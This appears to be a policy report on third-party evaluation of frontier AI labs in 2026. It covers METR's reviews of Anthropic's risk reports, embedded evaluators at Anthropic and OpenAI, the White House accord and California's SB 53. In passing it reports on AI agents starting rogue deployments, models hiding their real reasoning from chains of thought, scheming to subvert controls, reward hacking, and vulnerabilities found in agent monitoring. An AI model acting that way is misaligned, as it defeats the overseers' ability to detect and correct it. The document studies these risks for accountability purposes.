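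In May, METR published a review concluding that the survey was very weak evidence because Anthropic had asked too few people and given them too few possible answers. METR also objected to how Anthropic had framed the survey, and had found in earlier research that people answering similar surveys are often badly calibrated. In addition, one person had left a question blank, and Anthropic counted this as a no in its summary.

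A single answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose a company asks 20 employees whether a model could replace a researcher, and 19 say no while one leaves the question blank. A summary that reports 20 noes overstates the agreement, and the person who skipped the question may have had doubts. Even 20 real noes wouldn't prove that the whole staff agreed. If 14% of the staff would have said yes, a random sample of 20 would still contain no yeses about one time in 20.

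METR's more serious objection was to the structure of the argument. Anthropic had concentrated on whether a model could fully automate research and neglected the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research well before then. By the autumn, this possibility had become the main question about Anthropic's models.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of what had happened since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one. METR also wrote an updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, to go with corrections it expected Anthropic to make, but recommended reading the original.

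A careful reader of Anthropic's summary could have suspected that the survey was weak evidence, but could not have known from the summary alone that one of the answers counted as a "no" had been left blank.

### Google, Meta and OpenAI

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chain of thought. Each also shared confidential information about how it used and monitored AI and how fast its models were improving.

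METR examined whether the companies' AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It considered the agents' abilities, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very hard to detect or shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

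This puts the criticism of Anthropic in proportion, because METR's warning about rogue agents applied to agents inside frontier companies generally. However, readers of the report will find it hard to tell which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards. METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons and let companies remove or anonymise their confidential details. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not fully defend and did not think mattered much to the conclusion. A company could also have withdrawn partway through without the public knowing, so the four willing participants may not be typical of the industry.

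### The August report on misalignment

Anthropic published its second risk report, a 186-page document, on August 14, 2026. It covers the company's models as of July 15, including one that SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described as more capable than Claude Mythos 5. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was less sure of that rating, partly because its models had reached the top of its best tests.

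In the report, Anthropic admits several problems it could have kept to itself. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a case of direct training on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic also disclosed that its grading had put pressure on models' chains of thought. METR had warned about such pressure in 2025 because it can teach a model to leave its real reasoning out of its chain of thought.

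Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes an eight-part argument about misalignment. Anthropic claimed, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm if Anthropic was wrong. It also published Claude's review of the assessment, which may have caught some mistakes but wasn't independent, because Claude was reviewing an assessment of its own risks.

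Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut passages from it, but did neither.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher. It had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

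An argument that relies on a model's limits gets weaker as the model improves. If the argument had rested mainly on safeguards, Anthropic could have hoped to reuse them for the next model. According to METR, Anthropic will need much better evidence for its safeguards as its models improve.

Preparing for an outside review can also make a company check its own records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff were assembling transcripts for METR in August when they found the batch that their earlier search for break-ins had missed. They then widened the search from about 141,000 transcripts to roughly 481 million.

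### How much faster Anthropic is moving

METR's most thorough look at Anthropic began that month. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and the use of AI. They did not test the unreleased models themselves.

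METR published the results on November 5. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The estimate rests partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not other choices in the analysis. METR got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9 when it varied the assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks were, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4. One possible reason is that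 Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was.

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is also unclear how well the result carries over to open-ended work. A benchmark can measure whether a model solves a defined problem, but much of research is deciding which problem to work on.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain too. It was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, and one employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause.

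In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and it seems at first to conflict with the company moving only twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued that both figures could be roughly right. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

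Models improve through better methods and more training computation. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Better methods require both researchers and computers to run experiments on. Cotra's simple model gives the two equal weight, so with no extra computers, tripling the rate of improvement takes three squared, or nine, times as much labour. Cotra estimated that the required increase in labour would be 4 to 9 times at first, and perhaps 10 times by October because good ideas become harder to find. The calculation depends on its assumptions, but it shows why doubling the overall pace could mean a very large change in how researchers work.

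### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had given the public a more modest estimate in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the company thought AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

The private version of the same report was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa also reports that METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

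The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, so calling it false would be unfair. But "not yet" suggests that the threshold was still some distance away, and Anthropic privately thought it might already have crossed it. Nobody outside the company could have known how close the estimate was to the threshold.

The number two matters because Anthropic built it into its safety framework. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets its definition of dramatic acceleration if its models are improving, or are about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause.

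That is a different comparison from the one in Anthropic's public statement. Suppose the pace of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2, so AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). Anthropic could truthfully say that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, even though its models were improving twice as fast as before and AI was the main reason.

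METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on November 5, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. However, METR thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by July. Three days before the review, Anthropic had told investors that it might "imminently" meet its definition of dramatic acceleration. If that definition is the same as the early warning threshold, as it seems to be, Anthropic described to investors as a future event something METR thought might have happened by July. Cotra, who had access only to the public text, thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November.

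### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a warning that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", although METR could share its main conclusions freely. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to tell readers which conclusions depended on redacted evidence, and it included a table of what it could and could not discuss.

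The cuts removed material on some of the most important questions. Cotra noted that METR's reasons for thinking AI was behind most of the acceleration were missing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress was also missing. Readers learned that METR had found no obvious bottleneck, but could not see how it had looked for one.

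They therefore cannot settle disputes about the results. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computation used to train models, but Tadepalli means the computation used for experiments. A company whose researchers can suddenly test more ideas has good reason to buy more computers for those tests. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45. If both double, progress doubles, and the extra computation accounts for nearly half of the gain.

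The disagreement matters because, if experimental computing drives much of the acceleration, a government that wanted to slow it could restrict computers, which are easier to count than the hours of work that AI saves. Anthropic's data might show who is right, but outsiders can only compare models of what the data might look like.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is believable. Protecting proprietary information and avoiding speeding up rivals both favour redaction, which is convenient for Anthropic but doesn't make either concern false. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety framework, admitted the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". In 2025 it had gone further by telling the public that the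 redactions struck a reasonable balance.

Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence is stronger than the published evidence. But METR also warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full text, which would at least let someone other than METR and Anthropic judge it.

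The public part of the assessment was still valuable. The scores of unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. They also made it much harder to believe that Mythos was a single jump in otherwise steady progress, which someone looking only at released models could argue. Experts needed this information too. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

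### Agreeing with a weak argument

The flaws in Anthropic's reports matter even though METR kept agreeing with the company's conclusions, because a company can be right about a risk without having a reliable way to measure it. Suppose nine in ten frontier models pose a low risk. A company that always reports "low" will be right 90% of the time, and a reviewer will usually agree with it. That agreement shows very little about whether the company would notice a model that posed a higher risk.

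In March and May, METR was reassured partly by what had happened after Opus 4.6 went on sale. Neither Anthropic nor any other company can have that kind of evidence when deciding whether to release a model. If only a company's own staff use the model, as with Model 2 in the August report, the public may never have it either.

A member of the public could have found some of the weaknesses, such as Anthropic's odd inference that models that had been tricked were incapable. But only someone with access to Anthropic's files could have found the faults that best show how far to trust its account: the blank survey answer, the withheld examples of poor monitoring and the private estimate close to two.

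Reviews of this kind are slow. METR published its conclusions on automated research 113 days after the date the August report covers. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, with a system card that reported a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

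## The White House accord and embedded evaluators: audits that companies agree to

METR could check Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic had invited it. In September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, the heads of several AI companies said they would go further and host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. At the end of the month, six companies also promised the White House they would use outside auditors.

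No law requires either arrangement. The companies decide whom to let in, and they negotiate what the evaluators can see and publish.

### What the six companies signed

President Trump met the companies' leaders on September 29 and published their agreement the same day. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, give its title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and list the signers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Microsoft's absence is odd, because the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published eleven days earlier, cites support for embedded evaluators from five company leaders, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

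Under the accord, the companies agreed to four measures. They agreed to adopt technical controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give an internal team enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also agreed to bring in independent outside auditors or evaluators, and to have an independent committee of the board review the company's progress.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced any way of enforcing it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but not the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can act against businesses that deceive the public, so it would be the obvious agency to pursue a company that promised an audit and never held one.

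Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start". The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.

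### A deadline for hiring an auditor

The September text contained no dates. On December 3, the companies met the administration's AI task force, whose chair, Jay Clayton, used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission. The White House published deadlines that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them in full.

By December 31, 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

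These dates improve on the White House commitments of 2023, which let Google argue that a late model card broke no promise. But a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract on December 31. As Stan points out, there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. The deadlines also leave open whether the public, or even the government, will see the result.

The deadlines are also in a strange order, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need standards for the auditors to apply. Each company will write its own standards, so a developer with low ones could pass easily while a stricter developer failed. The "key areas" that the companies' controls must monitor were not yet fully defined either, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). Until they are, a company could leave out its most worrying activity, such as using an unreleased model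 for research, without breaking the accord.

### METR moves into Anthropic

The chief executives had made bolder promises before they went to the White House. Dario Amodei of Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on September 12. This was another case of one developer's openness putting pressure on another, although the Hugging Face attack had also given OpenAI a good reason to look cooperative.

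On October 15, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators would see the private evidence and tell the public their conclusions.

Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. InternetUA's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам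 зазирнути «під капот»* (2026) reports these terms.

On paper, this is close to what Amodei promised. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, published three weeks later, was heavily redacted, which is less encouraging. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from that report, but METR had begun the work in August, so older terms may have applied. Of the new categories, "model architecture" could cover a lot if Anthropic's lawyers read it broadly. METR's next major report should show whether the categories are narrow in practice.

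Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. The physical set-up is similar, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and their regulator can order the bank to change how it operates. Anthropic, by contrast, chose METR and is free to ignore its advice.

### OpenAI's four evaluators

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and gave each a particular job.

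Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting controls, that hard tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Apollo came up with this approach to testing claims and described it in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

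A specific claim is easier to disprove than a general assurance that the risk is low. One confirmed attempt at subversion would refute the claim about internal use. The claim about hard tests is weaker, because finding nothing may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Apollo therefore needs to report how hard it tried as well as what it found.

METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will check whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the task properly. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems.

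| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, safety practices, risk management and incidents | Four claims about subversion | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Duration | Began in October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
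| What the company can remove | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Extra limits on publication | No company veto | Staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about models used only internally |
| Can the evaluator discuss redactions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

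The ban on publishing results about internal models could be the most damaging of these terms, because the public is least able to study those models for itself. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will have access to at least one. If it found that OpenAI's tests worked on released models but failed on a stronger internal one, it could publish only the reassuring result. It will give the full results to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside OpenAI's management will know.

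The rule about staff conversations is easier to defend. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently. An engineer may misremember something or know only part of the story, and a formal confirmation gives the public a statement to hold OpenAI to. But the rule also gives OpenAI some control over whether the evidence most damaging to it is published. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that evidence was missing, but not how important it was.

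OpenAI had set out its general approach two months earlier. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's principles included time to fix problems before evaluators published them. This delay is standard practice for software flaws, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. It makes less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because attackers could not exploit that finding.

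### How far Altman's promise shrank

Transluce said its access was "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Outside researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

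OpenAI's leaders had missed what one of their own teams saw before the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator who could read the company's Slack messages might have made the connection, but one restricted to selected test results probably wouldn't have known to ask.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Evaluators can also ask to speak to other employees.

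In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was pleased with the choice of evaluators and that OpenAI had agreed to any of this without being forced, but he thought the programme clearly fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as keeping its promise under the White House accord, which Mowshowitz found plausible, but OpenAI did not mention what Altman had said on September 12. The accord may therefore have made it easier for OpenAI to retreat, because the company could point to a newer, less demanding promise.

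Neither OpenAI nor its critics can yet point to results, but a narrow assignment can still be useful. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March also found some. METR's *Updates* lists both exercises. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argued that access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

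But evaluators with a narrow assignment can find only the problems it covers. OpenAI decides which additional requests from Transluce to grant, so it could approve requests about a well-run area and refuse those about a poorly run one. Transluce will publish its requests and whether OpenAI agreed to them, which should make selective refusals embarrassing. Other evaluators would do well to copy this practice.

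### The three dismissals

By October 9, after Altman's pledge but before the programme launched, OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety. It accused them of sharing confidential information with METR. The three later said they feared OpenAI was backing away from its promise on embedded evaluators.

One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After OpenAI announced the November programme, he called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

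The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since a company can have a legitimate complaint about a leak while also narrowing what outsiders can see. A breach could be serious, because one leaked training method might be worth a great deal to a rival. But a technical contact's job is to share information with evaluators, and the public can't judge whether these employees went too far without knowing what they shared and what OpenAI had authorised.

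Whoever was right, other employees have learned that they can lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator. Someone with a half-formed worry may now keep it to themselves, particularly if OpenAI must know about the conversation beforehand. Whistleblower laws help only some of these people, because the laws mostly protect reports to officials or managers, not to outside evaluators such as METR. In their open letter, the evaluators ask companies not to retaliate against them for unflattering findings. They also ask for candid one-to-one conversations with staff, which are unlikely unless staff are protected from retaliation too.

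### Compared with a financial auditor

The accord's word "auditor" suggests the accountants who check a company's books. Financial auditors aren't fully independent either, because the companies they audit pay them. US law tries to manage this conflict with detailed rules, most of which Congress tightened after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. The year before, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing the company and $27 million from other work for it.

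At a listed company, independent directors must choose the auditor, set its fee and oversee its work. The managers whose figures the auditor checks aren't supposed to make those decisions. By contrast, each Transluce employee needs OpenAI's approval before the project starts. OpenAI can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable, but a company could use the same power to keep out a known critic. Transluce can at least take disputes to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

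A financial auditor can't own shares in its client or have a significant business relationship with it. Anthropic accepts part of this principle, saying evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. In their letter, the evaluators also say that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership under which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Even if Accenture does careful work, that relationship would be a serious problem under the rules for financial auditors.

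Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than an assessment. Help with fixing problems is useful, but the public shouldn't count it as an audit.

The evaluators have different policies on payment. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment. METR relies on donations but accepts free access and computing credits from the companies it studies. Apollo generally asks its clients for a market rate that never depends on the outcome, according to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo's approach is the closest to ordinary auditing. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure but makes the evaluator dependent on donors,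 who may lose interest or have their own views about AI.

The difference is greatest when the relationship ends. A listed US company can dismiss its auditor, but it must tell investors within four business days and disclose recent disagreements with the auditor. The auditor then writes a letter saying whether the company's account is accurate. An AI developer may not have to dismiss an evaluator to end the relationship. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, so OpenAI could decline to arrange another. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. The prospect of deeper access gives Transluce some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

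### The case against relying on METR

Critics say METR is too small, has no authority and is too close to the companies. The last complaint is partly about incentives, because METR can't do its most valuable work without the companies' cooperation. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack acknowledged this pressure. METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, which gives it a rare chance to compare them, but either company could cut off a large part of its work if offended.

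METR has told the public that Anthropic's arguments were inadequate and that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked, which is reasonable evidence against the charge that METR is soft. But METR also agreed that the risk was low. A harder test will come if METR concludes that a risk is high and a company wants to release the model anyway.

The complaint about size is harder to answer. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, a large sum for a nonprofit. Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate, spends that much in about nine hours. METR also has to compete with the companies for researchers, and six people can't follow everything inside a company that size.

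METR can't demand documents, fine a company or delay a release. An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, stated that METR had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". METR's work has grown since then, but it has gained no new powers. If Anthropic names METR as the external auditor it must hire by December 31, METR will hold a title that it disclaimed in that post.

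### More than one opinion

More than 100 people signed the evaluators' letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and staff from METR and Transluce. The signatories want evaluators to control their own reports, redactions to be limited in scope and time, and funding to continue even when the findings are unwelcome. They also want companies to bring in several evaluators to cover a range of major risks, and to let those evaluators publish their disagreements.

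A calculation shows why that last condition is valuable. Suppose an evaluator has a 70% chance of spotting a serious problem. If three evaluators study the same question and all publish, there is a 97% chance that at least one will spot it (1 − 0.3³). If the company can instead publish only the report it likes best, there is a 66% chance that at least one evaluator will have missed the problem and written a reassuring report (1 − 0.7³). In practice, extra evaluators would help less than this, because people with similar training and tools tend to miss the same things.

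OpenAI has four evaluators but has given them mostly different questions. METR and Apollo may both examine what happens during training. The public will mainly have Transluce's opinion, as redacted by OpenAI, on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.

The signers also say that embedded evaluators should add to public disclosure and wider access for researchers, not replace them. Otherwise, a company could argue that it no longer needs to publish something because METR has seen it.

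### What an auditor would check against

A financial auditor can state an opinion in a few sentences because accounting rules define what correct accounts look like. AI has no equivalent rules, so two competent evaluators could look at the same evidence about a model and disagree about whether its risk was "low" without either having made a mistake.

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that, for this reason, the evidence itself should be public. If no settled standard exists, an approved auditor's verdict is mainly that auditor's opinion. Other experts need to see the reasoning to challenge it, and a standard might also develop through those challenges. In the dispute over what caused Anthropic's acceleration, for example, critics had a serious alternative explanation but could not test it without the redacted data.

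Companies would answer that their rivals want some of this evidence, and for training methods this is a fair objection. Cotra's argument is stronger for material such as survey design, monitors' error rates and the reasons for a risk rating, which would help a competitor much less in building a better model. Where evidence has to stay secret, a second evaluator or a government body could examine it, so that the public would not have to rely on one evaluator.

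Another proposal is for an industry standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation funded by its members. FINRA writes rules for US stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine them or ban them from the business. An AI version could define the accord's "key areas", set common standards for evaluators, and collect fees from every developer so that no evaluator relied for funding on the company it was inspecting.

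Federal law, however, requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. These brokers can't escape an inspection by resigning and carrying on as before, but an AI developer could unless Congress made membership compulsory. Microsoft and Amazon have already stayed out of the accord.

The small number of frontier developers would cause problems too. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single broker has much influence over its rules. Half a dozen AI companies would write standards for themselves and their closest competitors. They might agree on rules that are easy for all of them to meet, or on expensive ones that keep newcomers out. Independent directors and a government veto would reduce both dangers, but the White House would then have to accept some of the regulation the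 accord was meant to avoid.

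## California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act: reporting required by law

Unlike the White House accord, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act are legally binding. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

SB 53 mostly requires developers to do what the leading ones already did, and it lets each company write its own safety standard. The EU asks for more information, but much of it goes only to officials.

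Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing a tougher bill. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. According to an earlier Assembly analysis, the July 2025 version would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

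### Who has to report in California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the bill's duties apply only to large frontier developers.

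Revenue is an odd test for an industry where investors pay for training. Reflection AI was valued at $25 billion before it had released a model. If a company like that trained a frontier model, it would have to report serious incidents and publish a few basic facts about the model, but it would not need a safety framework. The clause that sets fines also applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that hid an incident would face no fine under it.

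### A framework with no minimum standard

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages the risks of using models internally.

SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to each subject but doesn't set a minimum standard. It wouldn't clearly rule out xAI's old limit, which was that its model should lie less than half the time on an honesty test. A company could probably also comply with the item on outside assessors by explaining that it seldom uses them.

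SB 53 does add a penalty for breaking the framework while it is in force. A company can still weaken its framework at any time, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. This is less than the full list of changes that Zhu proposed. The law therefore makes it riskier for a company to break an expensive promise quietly, but does little to discourage it from withdrawing the promise openly.

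Companies can also put their more ambitious promises in a separate document, as Anthropic can with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The law requires companies to follow the framework they publish to comply with it, so breaking a promise that appears only in the other document might not count as a violation.

### The report with a new model

SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report by the time they make a new or substantially modified frontier model available to others. The report must give the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions, along with the developer's website and a way to contact it. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers can meet these requirements by publishing the information in a system card.

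SB 53 deals with the late model cards of 2025 fairly well. The 2023 White House commitments had no deadline, but a company now breaks the law if it publishes its risk results three weeks after releasing a frontier model. However, a developer doesn't count as deploying a model if it shares it mainly to develop or evaluate it, and a company might try to claim this exception for a public "preview". Google would have had difficulty making that argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it was offering to college students.

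The law is weaker on testing. A company must summarise only the assessments that its own framework requires, so a company that promises few tests produces a short report. Dye's problem of the uninformed firm therefore remains, but it is milder because outsiders can at least read the framework to find out which tests the company said it would run.

Companies may remove trade secrets and information that could threaten security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the full version for five years, so a court could later check whether a redaction was justified.

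SB 53 also bans companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. The ban covers more than the required documents, so it could apply to an interview or a blog post. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. Anthropic would probably rely on that exemption if anyone challenged its public claim that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, because the claim matched its best estimate.

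### Which incidents count

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition is narrow. It covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if someone is killed or injured as a result
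- loss of control of a model, with the same condition
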